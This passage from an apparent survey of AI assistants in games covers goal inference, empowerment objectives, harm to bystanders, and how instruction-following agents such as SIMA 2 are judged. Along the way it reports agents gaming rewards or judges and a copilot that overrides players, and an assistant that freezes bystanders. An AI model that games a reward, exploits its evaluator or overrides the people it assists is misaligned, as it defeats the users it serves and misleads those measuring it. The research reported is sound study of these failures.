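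Milli and Dragan (2019) explain the choice in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* with the example of a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. The robot watches a person who can reach a destination equally well over the grass or along the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person, who cares only about getting there, takes either route with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

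Suppose a robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. If the robot reads the person literally, it lowers the chance that grass is allowed to one in three. If it assumes the person is teaching, it lowers the chance to zero, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. The robot learns too little if it reads a teacher literally, and becomes too sure that grass is forbidden if it wrongly assumes the person is teaching.

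Learning too much is the more harmful error on average. Call the literal and pedagogic person H₀ and H₁, and let R₀ and R₁ be the robots that respond best to each. Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared payoff U,

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best partner for H₁, and the third holds because R₀ is the best partner for H₀. For the second, we assume that a pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does, which could fail if the person's attempts at teaching were confusing. When all three hold, taking a teacher literally is never worse than looking for lessons in the actions of someone who is not teaching.

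They then tested this on recordings of 60 people playing a simple game on a grid. Each of three tile colors could be safe or dangerous, and the robot had to infer which from the path a player took. In half of the experiment, people were asked only to score points. In the other half, they also earned a bonus for how well another person did after watching them. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who were not teaching. More surprisingly, it was no better than the literal robot with people who were teaching. Its accuracy was slightly lower, but not significantly so.

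One reason the literal robot did better with real people is that people who intend to teach do not always do so. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. But when Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot still identified the tiles correctly 90% of the time, enough to outperform the literal robot. Real people must also have differed from the model in other ways, under which the literal robot performed better.

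A more accurate model of people does not necessarily solve this problem. Milli and Dragan give an example with two possible goals, three possible actions and nine observations:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times seen under goal 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times seen under goal 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models' probabilities under goal 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| First model's probabilities under goal 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
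| Second model's probabilities under goal 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model predicts actions better, giving the nine actions four times the combined probability that the second does. But only action 2 leaves any doubt about the goal. After that action, the first model gives each goal a 50% chance, while the second gives goal 2 a two-thirds chance. Goal 2 was the true goal in two of the three cases where action 2 was taken, so the second model gives the true goals in those cases a combined probability of 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the first. Designers often choose a human model by how well it predicts actions, but this can select a model that is worse at inferring what people want.

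In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) defend the pedagogic reading. They describe a literal assistant that a player cannot correct. The player and the assistant each have one block left to place. If the player wants shape X, both blocks belong at the side. If the player wants shape Y, one belongs at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns +1 and each misplaced one −1.

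Suppose the assistant starts 80% sure that the player wants Y, but the player wants X and places a block at the side. A literal player who wanted Y would do this half the time, so the assistant's confidence in X rises only from 20% to 33%, and it puts its block on top. If the player starts on top instead, the assistant becomes certain of Y and puts its block at the side. Either way, they build Y. Assuming that the player is more rational would not help, because side and top are equally good first moves for someone building Y alone.

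A pedagogic assistant reasons one step further. A player who wanted Y would start on top, since that leaves the assistant in no doubt. The assistant therefore concludes that a player who starts at the side wants X, so it adds its block at the side and completes the right shape. The player loses nothing by signalling the goal this way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that whenever the player can signal every goal without loss, a single round of this reasoning gives the best possible result.

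Working out the average rewards for the 80% example shows that the two results are compatible:

| Assistant | Player | Reward if the player wants Y | Reward if the player wants X | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Literal | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

The averages follow Milli and Dragan's ranking. With literal players, who do not teach, the literal assistant scores higher on average, but it does so by always building the shape it expected. Players who want the less common shape therefore never get it, however they act. The pedagogic assistant's average is lower because it misreads half of the literal players who want Y, but any player who learns the signal can get either shape.

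Which assistant is better depends on whether the designer cares more about the average player or about every player being able to get what they want. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac emphasize the second. Their evidence so far is a proof and a simulated example with no human participants. The failure they describe arises when the player has only one move left. In a longer game, even a literal assistant can recover if the player breaks the wrong block, as the Minecraft assistant did with the wall that was too high.

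## Helping a player by keeping more options open

The assistants in the previous section try to work out what the player wants, and a wrong guess can leave the player worse off than no help. An assistant can avoid guessing by aiming instead to give the player more control over what happens next. For example, if boxes trap a player in a corner, moving one away helps with almost any goal. The usual measure of this control is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005.

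### Measuring control in bits

Empowerment is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a player's action A and the state S some steps later, it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

The entropy H(S) measures how uncertain an observer is about the later state S before learning the action A. H(S | A) measures the uncertainty that remains after the observer learns A. The entropy of n equally likely outcomes is log₂ n bits.

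Suppose a player can try to step north, south, east or west. With boxes on all four sides, every action leaves the player in the same place, so empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. With no boxes and all four steps equally likely, H(S) is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The action determines where the player ends up, so H(S | A) is 0 and empowerment is 2 bits. If only one of the four boxes is removed, the player can either move or stay put, so empowerment is at most 1 bit.

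Empowerment depends on how much the player's actions affect the outcome, as well as on how many outcomes are possible. If a strong wind always overrode the player's move and pushed them in a random direction, they could still end up in any of the four places but would have 0 bits of empowerment. If the wind did this half the time, they would have 0.45 bits.

### What a player could do and what a player does

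Mutual information also depends on how often the player takes each action. The original definition of empowerment uses whichever mix of actions gives the highest value, so it measures how much influence the player could have. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) instead uses "effective empowerment", which measures influence under the player's actual behavior. This is easier to estimate because an assistant can observe what a player does but not everything the player might do.

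| Situation | Maximum empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| No boxes, each direction equally often | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| No boxes, north 85% of the time and the rest 5% each | 2 bits | 0.85 bits |
| No boxes, always north | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Boxes on every side except north, always north | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The last two rows show a problem with effective empowerment. A player who always acts the same way has none, so an assistant gets no reward for clearing the boxes. It could, however, get a reward for making the player less predictable. Suppose it drops a box in the player's path, and the left and right routes around it are equally long. If the player picks one at random, effective empowerment at that step rises from 0 to 1 bit, but the player has farther to walk.

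The problem is smaller if players have different goals that the assistant cannot see. For example, four players might each walk straight to a different exit. Each is perfectly predictable, but an assistant that does not know which player it has is equally likely to see any of the four directions, so it measures 2 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a general version of this. If players pursue their goals without randomness, all the information in their actions comes from differences between their goals. The assistant's reward then depends on whether players with different goals end up in different places.

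### From trapped players to a lunar lander

Game researchers had already used empowerment to control characters. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) describes a computer-controlled companion that protects and helps the player because it maximizes the player's empowerment. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) creates an adversary that minimizes that empowerment. Both characters need a lot of computation, because the number of possible action sequences grows quickly with each step the program looks ahead.

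*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared empowerment with goal inference in a small grid world. A simulated player was trapped by boxes it could not move. An assistant could push the boxes into neighboring free squares but had no access to the player's goal. The assistant estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes. The table shows how often the player reached the goal in 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in parentheses.

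| Assistant | Player trapped in a corner | Player trapped in the center |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a box on top of the real goal. The player then waited beside the box, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and neither made further progress. An assistant that maximized empowerment would have moved the box, but its help was slower because it cleared space in general instead of opening the shortest path. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. The table supports this because inference is better when the assistant has a short, correct list of goals, while empowerment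 is safer without one.

They then tested the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's inputs but could not see the flags. One version learned only from the game's reward for landing successfully. The other also received a small bonus for empowerment, which the researchers approximated by simulating ten random continuations and measuring how widely the lander's final positions varied. This approximation is much faster to compute, but it does not separate the player's influence from random disturbances such as the wind in the earlier example.

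Each person played 50 rounds with each copilot. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). The copilot with the bonus had learned to slow and steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. Players also rated it as making parts of the task easier. They reported somewhat more control with it, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Some noticed that they had less command of the side thrusters.

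When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A craft in the air can still go in many directions but can't move once it has landed, so the objective discouraged landing, which every player wanted to do.

### Learning the measure from play

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers that did not need a simulator. They rewarded a helper for the number or variety of states that another agent could reach, which they estimated by watching that agent play. In one test, the helper had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the other agent. The helpers sometimes matched or outperformed helpers trained on the other agent's own reward.

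One simple measure is based only on the other agent's next action, and it rewards the helper when that action is hard to predict. This works if the agent is unpredictable because it has several good options, but an agent that is lost or confused is also hard to predict.

Myers and colleagues developed a way to estimate effective empowerment in larger games. Their method trains networks to score how likely a future state is, once with knowledge of the player's current action and once without it. The difference between the scores estimates

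log [P(future state | current state, player's action) / P(future state | current state)].

An action that makes some future state four times as likely scores 2 bits, the base-2 logarithm of four. The average of this score over play equals the mutual information between actions and future states, so the assistant can use the score as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

In AvE's grid world, the new method did about as well as the old one with two boxes and much better with more, where the old method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Myers and colleagues also tested it in Overcooked, the cooking game from an earlier section, with a clone of human play as the partner:

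| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

In tests without human participants, the new method scored highest in all three kitchens. However, acting at random beat AvE in all three and did about as well as reward inference or better, so those two methods were weak competitors.

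In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added a second onion, even though another pot was nearly full. This increased the effect of the partner's action, but finishing the nearly full pot would probably have produced soup sooner.

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment E and the player's average reward J:

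J ≥ (e/β) × √E.

Here e is about 2.72, and β measures how consistently the player chooses better actions. Raising E raises the minimum reward the player can expect. The proof assumes a very long horizon, a world in which every state is reachable, and players whose goals are spread evenly over all states. Real players' goals are less evenly spread, because few players aim to reach a random corner. Doubling β halves the minimum, so the guarantee is weaker for more skilled players. Since this is only a lower bound, a player may earn more in a situation with less empowerment.

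The best recent evidence with people comes from outside games. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to suggest code. If the next few words are easy to predict, typing them gives the programmer little influence over the finished program. The assistant therefore learns to write the predictable code and stop where the programmer has a real choice. A similar assistant in a game would walk the player down a corridor and return control at the fork.

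In practice, this method is imitation with a rule for when to stop. The assistant learned to take programs from a dataset, cut off at random points, and continue them with the original text. Each training continuation ended where its total probability, according to another model, fell below a threshold.

Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model that could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time. They accepted 8.08% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.18% of the untrained one's, and 78% said they would rather use the trained one. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person versus 333, and they were about half as long. People may have preferred it simply because it interrupted them less, and the study did not compare it with another assistant that was equally brief.

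### Options that nobody wants

Empowerment treats every state as equally worth reaching. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how badly this can go with the example of a player who has three steps and one of four possible goals. The assistant can either open the way to the goals or connect a board of seven switches unrelated to them.

With the board, the player can flip one switch or do nothing at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the way open, the player can reach one of four goals at one of three steps or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.7 bits.

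| The assistant offers | Maximum empowerment | Information from players pursuing their goals | Players who reach their goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven useless switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| A way to the goals | 3.7 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

An assistant that maximizes the original measure connects the switches. One that maximizes the effective version makes the right choice, because players with goals ignore the switches. But the effective version fails in another of the paper's examples, where a player has two goals and reaches the chosen one 90% of the time. If the controls are secretly swapped, so that pursuing either goal leads to the other, the player never succeeds. The information is 0.9 bits in both cases, because the player's actions still determine the outcome. A player who noticed the swap could adapt, and the proof by Myers and colleagues assumes that players do.

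Keeping options open can also conflict with goals that require giving some up. Myers and colleagues, for example, do not want an assistant to hinder a family from having a child because the family could then travel less freely. In Minecraft, building a house means putting up walls that block movement, so an assistant that tried to maximize the number of places the player could walk to would have a reason to leave the walls unfinished.

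### What happens to a bystander

These objectives count only the player's options, but many games include other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander, someone who shares the space but whom the assistant is not trying to help. The setting is a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk toward a goal square, earn a point for reaching it and then get a new goal elsewhere. The assistant moves boxes to help the user.

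The researchers trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach the goal. They call the second method goal inference, but according to their appendix, this assistant could see the user's goal. Its results therefore don't include the effect of wrong guesses about that goal.

They estimated empowerment by trying each possible first action and then having everyone move at random, for three steps in total. This estimate therefore does not give a score of zero to a user who always walks straight to the goal, whereas a measure based on real behavior would.

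To measure harm, Yang and colleagues added up the bystander's empowerment over a game, giving later steps less weight. They compared the total under the trained assistant with the total under an assistant that acts at random. If the total is lower under the trained assistant, it has disempowered the bystander.

Their theorem gives a sufficient condition for this. It concerns actions that increase the user's present and future empowerment but reduce the bystander's. Suppose the trained assistant takes ten more of these actions than the random one, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. The total loss is then at least 2 bits. If all other differences between the assistants restore at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off. The theorem mostly just adds up losses and gains, and it does not predict how often an assistant will take such actions.

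The experiments tested this in 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Helps the user reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box remotely | 31% | 58% |
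| Move any box remotely and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives did not differ significantly when the assistant had to stand next to a box to move it. In one layout, the assistant that maximized empowerment pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the game.

When the assistant could control the boxes remotely, maximizing empowerment did less harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant had more ways to help the user and so was less likely to get in the bystander's way. It also had some reason to clear parts of the grid that the user was not heading for, because the user could then go there, whereas the assistant that knew the goal had no reason to do this.

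Freezing stopped the bystander from moving for three steps. This could benefit the assistant that was given the goal, because a bystander can wander into the user's path and the assistant's objective did not penalize freezing. The other assistant's estimate of the user's options was based on the bystander moving at random. Yang and colleagues think this removed the incentive to freeze, because the estimate already accounted for the bystander's movements.

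If they are right, the low figure of 27% is due as much to the estimation method as to the idea of empowerment. An assistant that predicted the bystander's real movements might find that freezing the bystander gives the user more room, but the experiment did not test this.

Using a random assistant as the baseline also affects what counts as harm. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the trained assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so the bystander counted as disempowered. If the baseline had been an assistant that did nothing, the trained one would have caused no harm here. The percentages therefore include both failures to help and active interference. They also come from a crowded grid with simulated people who never changed their behavior in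 response to the assistant.

### Counting everyone

An obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts. The original objective had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The combined objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward and the bystander more. To use the combined objective, someone has to decide how much each person counts, and the assistant needs to know what actions every bystander can take.

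Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a different measure that counts goals people can reach instead of information. If C is a person's chance of reaching a goal when they try, reduced for delay, that person's power is

log₂ Σ C²,

where the sum covers all the goals the person might have. Someone who can reach any of four goals immediately and with certainty has 2 bits. Someone with a 50% chance at each has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The useless switches add nothing to this measure, and swapping the controls reduces it.

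Their formula for combining several people's power gives more weight to those with less. In one version, the total is −log₂ Σ 2^(−I), where I is each person's power in bits. Two people with 2 bits each get a total of 1, while one with 4 bits and one with none get about −0.1. Adding up their power would give 4 bits in both cases, so an assistant would have no reason to prefer the equal split.

Heitzig and Potham derive these formulas from a list of desirable properties and work out what they imply in simplified situations, but have not yet tested them with people. The assistant needs a list of the goals people might have and a model of how they would pursue each one, though it does not have to guess which goal a person has. If the list leaves out what a player wants, the assistant has no reason to keep that option open.

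## Giving a game agent its goal in words

The assistants in the last two sections either infer the player's goal or try to help without knowing it. Players could instead give the assistant instructions, such as "find wood" or "cover me". Designers then need an agent that can turn words into actions, and a way to judge whether it did what the player asked.

Some agents turn an instruction into ready-made commands that the game's software carries out, while others have to press keys and move the mouse as a person would. Luo and colleagues point out that the first kind gets different support from the game, so a fair comparison has to consider how much of the work is done by the agent and how much by the software.

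An agent that uses the keyboard and mouse can learn by behavior cloning, as the video-trained agents did. Its network receives the instruction along with the screen images and learns π(a | screen, instruction), the probability of each action given both. Given the instruction "find wood", the agent imitates what people did on similar screens when told to find wood.

### Pairing instructions with play

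Google DeepMind trained an agent called SIMA to follow instructions in words across many games. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) trained it to imitate human play from more than ten 3D environments, including the space exploration game No Man's Sky and the Viking survival game Valheim. They focused on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out.

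Researchers paired words with play in two ways. In some sessions, people played freely and someone added instructions to the recordings later. In others, one person watched the screen and told the player what to do. Labels added later can misstate the player's reasons. For example, a recording of someone cutting down a tree to clear a path might be labeled "find wood". In the two-person sessions, the instruction came first and was the reason for the player's actions.

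An agent can also learn to ignore the words. If the screen shows a carrot, a knife and a cutting board, it may cut the carrot whatever the instruction says. Abi Raad and colleagues reduced this problem by running the network twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerating the difference. For each action, they adjusted the score that the network converts into a probability:

adjusted score = score with instruction + λ × (score with instruction − score without it).

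Suppose an agent at a fork turns left 30% of the time without an instruction and 60% of the time when told to turn left. With λ = 1, the adjustment raises the 60% to 84%. In three research environments, agents followed instructions noticeably better with the adjustment.

On a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, SIMA succeeded 34% of the time. A version that never received instructions succeeded 11% of the time, so the instructions mattered. Experienced players succeeded only 60% of the time, partly because the judges failed anyone who did something irrelevant first. Some players, for example, opened the starship menu when told to recharge the mining beam.

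### Adding a language model

SIMA's vocabulary was limited to the words in its annotated recordings. Its November 2025 successor, SIMA 2, is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) fine-tuned this model on recordings paired with instructions, mixed with Gemini's ordinary training data to preserve its other abilities. The fine-tuned model still scored 8% to 20% lower than the original on tests of coding, math and science.

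The researchers wanted an agent that could think and talk while it played, but recordings of people playing do not contain their reasoning. They had a larger Gemini model write suitable thoughts and dialogue for a small set of recordings. Some of these examples included stretches with no activity, to teach the agent to stay still after finishing a task. The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks that each had a saved starting point, an instruction and a program to check for success.

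SIMA 2 outputs text, which software converts into keypresses, mouse movements and speech. When a user told it to go to the house colored like a ripe tomato, it wrote that this meant the red house, then went there. It can also follow instructions in French or Chinese, although all its gameplay training was in English. But a model also needs gameplay training to play well. Without it, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

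In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA's success rate and came close to matching experienced players. *Google's SIMA 2 agent uses Gemini to reason and act*, a news report on its release, gave success rates of 31% for SIMA and 71% for people on complex tasks. The people had the same time limits as the agents, some as short as three seconds, and did better without time limits. Combat remained one of SIMA 2's weaker skills.

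The SIMA Team also tested both agents in Minecraft and in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village. Neither agent had trained on these games, and SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher in each. First-time players succeeded at 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. The researchers think SIMA 2 is approaching the level of these players, but they warn against direct comparisons. People more often ran out of time, while the agents failed because they explored poorly.

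### Deciding whether the agent succeeded

The instruction is only part of the objective, because reinforcement learning also needs a reward. "Find wood" does not specify whether seeing a tree is enough, how much wood to collect or how long the search may take. The person or program that judges the result has to settle these questions.

Designers cannot avoid them by measuring how well an agent predicts human actions. Abi Raad and colleagues found that, beyond the most basic skills, this was at best weakly related to how well the agent carried out instructions. They and later researchers have used several kinds of judge:

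| Judge | How it decides | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| People | Watch a video of the attempt | Slow, expensive and sometimes in disagreement |
| Screen reader | Looks for text such as a message that the player has collected wood | Works only for events that the game displays |
| Game-state checker | Reads positions, speeds and events from the game's software | Needs access to that data and an exact rule for each task |
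| Language model | Scores a video against written criteria | Its mistakes can become part of the training objective |

SIMA's human judges had each played the game for at least 16 hours, and five judges usually rated each video. If each judge were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But extra judges help less when the instruction is unclear. Abi Raad and colleagues note that a perfect score may be impossible because judges disagree about the more ambiguous tasks.

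Using a program to read the on-screen text is cheaper, but it can count an accident as a success. In the first SIMA tests, a task could count as complete as soon as the right text appeared, so an agent pressing keys at random might pass by opening the correct menu for an instant. For SIMA 2, the researchers required the text to stay on the screen for several seconds where this made sense. In some tasks, they also limited how much the agent could do after finishing. SIMA scored lower on the new tests, but these also included more tasks and longer sequences of instructions, so we can't tell from the drop how many of its earlier successes were accidental.

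### Checking the state of the game

A game-state checker does not have to rely on what appears on the screen. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) built one in *GTAGym* for tasks from the crime game Grand Theft Auto V. They divided 75 story missions into smaller tasks and selected 150, of which 47 involve aiming at targets in images from the game. The other 103 take place in a 3D reconstruction that runs in a web browser, where the checker can read the position and speed of everything involved.

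Each kind of task has an exact rule for success. To follow someone on foot, the agent must stay within 20 meters until that person arrives, and it fails as soon as it falls farther behind. To stop a car, it must hit the car from the front and hold it at 3 meters per second or less for 1.5 seconds, so a car that slows down for a corner does not count. The agent cannot pass by announcing that it has finished, and it gets no credit for partial success.

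These rules remove disagreement about the result, but they check only what the designers wrote down. An agent passes whether it stays 1 meter or 19 meters behind its target, though a player who asked a teammate to stay close would care about the difference.

Chen and colleagues tested six language models and three people who had completed the original game. The table shows the results for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, when the instruction appeared only in the first image.

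| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to a destination | 100% | 100% |
| Following | 94% | 100% |
| Driving to a destination | 72% | 90% |
| Stopping a moving target | 41% | 82% |
| Escaping pursuers | 25% | 81% |
| Flying | 8% | 46% |
| All 150 tasks, including those not listed | 70.9% | 89.8% |

In a related test with written instructions, Chen and colleagues identified the first mistake in each of 565 attempts. About 63% of these mistakes were in control, such as steering too far or braking too late, rather than in understanding the goal. Another 20% were in perception and 17% in planning.

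The checker can also provide a reward for training. For tasks that involve walking to a destination, Chen and colleagues used

R = S + 0.3 × (1 − S) × P − 0.1 × L.

S is 1 if the agent arrives and 0 otherwise. P is the fraction of the starting distance the agent has covered by the end, and L is 1 if it took more than 100 turns.

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Arrives within 100 turns | 1 |
| Arrives after more than 100 turns | 0.9 |
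| Ends halfway there within 100 turns | 0.15 |
| Ends just short of the destination after more than 100 turns | Almost 0.2 |
| Gets no closer in more than 100 turns | −0.1 |

An agent that earns points for progress can learn to collect them forever, as the boat in CoastRunners did. This formula avoids the problem because it counts only the final distance and caps the reward for an incomplete attempt at 0.3. It also measures distance along a route the agent could walk, so standing on the wrong side of a wall does not count as close.

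After training on 50 walking tasks, the smaller model Qwen3.8-27B improved from 54% to 73% on new ones. It also completed 23 of 100 tasks in the original game, up from 15, although chance could explain some of that gain. There was no automatic checker for the original game, so people watched the recordings for signs of success, such as the route disappearing from the map on arrival.

### Letting a language model set and score the tasks

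Writing a rule to judge success on every possible instruction is impractical, so the SIMA Team used Gemini to score SIMA 2's practice in the game ASKA. One Gemini model proposed a task that seemed achievable, SIMA 2 attempted it, and another Gemini model scored a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. The score depended on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions, and 50 or more counted as success. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts.

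Google DeepMind (2025) describes this process as independent of human demonstrations and intervention. But people still influenced the objective, because the researchers had adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences on a small set of recordings.

SIMA 2 at first passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training, it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. But the same judge provided both the training scores and the final scores, so an agent that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would also have improved by this measure.

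A separate test provides better evidence because its result did not depend on Gemini's assessment of a video. After SIMA 2 had practiced on tasks that Gemini proposed, the researchers gave it instructions themselves and tracked how far it got in the game. It progressed much further than before and built a shelter within an hour.

Even a fairly accurate judge can mislead an agent that usually fails. Suppose an agent completes a hard task in 5 attempts out of 100, and the judge recognizes all 5 but also accepts 10% of the failures. The judge then approves 14.5 attempts on average, and about two-thirds of them are failures. The NetHack agent exploited this kind of error when it reached a false Oracle by hallucinating. The SIMA Team does not report how often Gemini accepted incomplete work.

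### Answering in time

GTAGym normally pauses the game while a model chooses its next action. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, without the pause, so about 14 seconds of game time passed per decision. The model's success rate on the 3D tasks fell from 62% to 40%. It failed every task that involved following, stopping or escaping from someone, but still completed all the walking tasks, where nothing happens if the agent stands still.

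Fourteen seconds is too long for a teammate in a shooting game to respond to "cover me". The South Korean company Krafton ran a public test of a faster system, PUBG Ally, from June 17 to July 1, 2026. The test took place in PUBG: Battlegrounds, a game in which the last surviving player or team wins. Each player formed a team of two with a character called Ella and spoke to her through a microphone. GamesBeat suggested that such a partner might appeal to players because human strangers often wander off and leave their teammates exposed.

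NVIDIA, which supplied some of the technology, describes a chain of three models. The first converts the player's speech into text. The second, a language model with 2 billion parameters, analyzes the situation and writes a response. The third speaks the response aloud. The language model runs on the player's computer.

Krafton's announcement, published by 蕃新聞 as *《絕地求生》開啟「PUBG Ally」AI 夥伴測試，迎來 CPC 共同遊玩新時代！* (2026), says the AI partner Ella is designed to move and pick up items with very little delay, while her strategic choices take the state of the match and the conversation into account. If a player says "cover me", for example, a slower part of the system might choose where to go and a faster part would handle the running. The announcement does not explain how the two parts are connected or what objective Krafton used to train them.

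Krafton developed the system through tens of thousands of matches at internet cafes, according to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*. After the public test, Krafton's head of game AI research said that players dislike bots that play too well (곽, 2026, *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"*). The company is therefore developing versions at several skill levels, up to a human player's.

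Krafton's Hyunseung Kim was due to discuss lessons from the live test in a talk on November 10. The talk's abstract, *From NPCs to Teammates* (AI and Games Conference, 2026), gives no figures for how often Ella did what players asked.

### When the order is not enough

A player who says "cover me" may want the agent to shoot at an enemy, watch the player's back or stand guard while the player heals. SIMA 2 can ask a question when a request is ambiguous, but the SIMA Team does not report how often it does so or whether it asks at the right moments. Frequent questions would be a nuisance during a fight.

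An agent can also understand its goal and later lose track of it. In GTAGym, software shortens the record of earlier turns when it grows too long. The model Kimi K3 correctly identified its goal as reaching a rooftop, but after the record was shortened, it pursued a driving goal instead, and its later summary left out the rooftop. Shortened records also helped in many cases by preserving what a model had already tried, and all six models scored higher overall with them than when the software dropped old turns.

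The SIMA Team describes a mild case of an agent taking an order literally. A user told SIMA 2, working with a larger Gemini model, to do the opposite of whatever it was told from then on. It went left when told to go right and stayed on the ground when told to jump. When the user ended with "Was nice to play!", it replied that it had not enjoyed playing, even though the user's goodbye was not an order. The researchers present the exchange as a success, and the user may have been joking. They describe no case in which literal obedience spoiled a player's game.

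The paper also reports no test of orders that conflict with what the player is apparently trying to do. If a player says "wait here", walks ahead and is badly wounded, a good teammate would probably come to help. In the nearest published test, researchers working on the original SIMA interrupted one instruction with another and checked whether the agent switched to the new one. That test measures obedience to the latest order, so an agent that kept waiting would pass. An agent in an assistance game would treat the order only as evidence of what the player wants, and the wound as further evidence.

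## Rewarding an agent for what the player gets out of the game

An AI teammate can follow every order and win the match but still spoil the game for the player. If it kills every enemy before the player arrives, it meets the game's objective but leaves the player with nothing to do.

*Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a player and an agent must get a coin, and they stand on either side of an obstacle that only the agent can move. The agent can push the obstacle toward the player and take the coin itself, or pull it back and let the player take the coin. The game gives the same reward either way, so the designers need another objective if they want the agent to prefer letting the player take it.

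### Choosing what to count

Gao and colleagues, most of them at Tencent, built an objective that rewards an agent for what the player gets out of Honor of Kings, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. They started with Wukong, an agent trained to win that plays about as well as the top 1% of human players.

They asked 30 experienced players to choose up to five goals from a list of eight or add their own. A high MVP score, which rates a player's individual performance, received the most votes, ahead of winning. The researchers turned it and the next three personal goals into points:

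| Goal | What earns the player points |
|---|---|
| MVP score | 1 for a kill or assist, −1 for dying, and further points for damaging enemies and staying healthy |
| Participation | Up to 1 for taking part in team fights |
| Highlights | 2 for a multiple kill |
| Resources | 1 for collecting certain power-ups or healing items |

### Counting only the gain

The simplest method adds the player's points to the agent's own reward. But a good player earns many of these points anyway, so the agent can be rewarded without helping. Gao and colleagues therefore tried to reward only the gain above a baseline.

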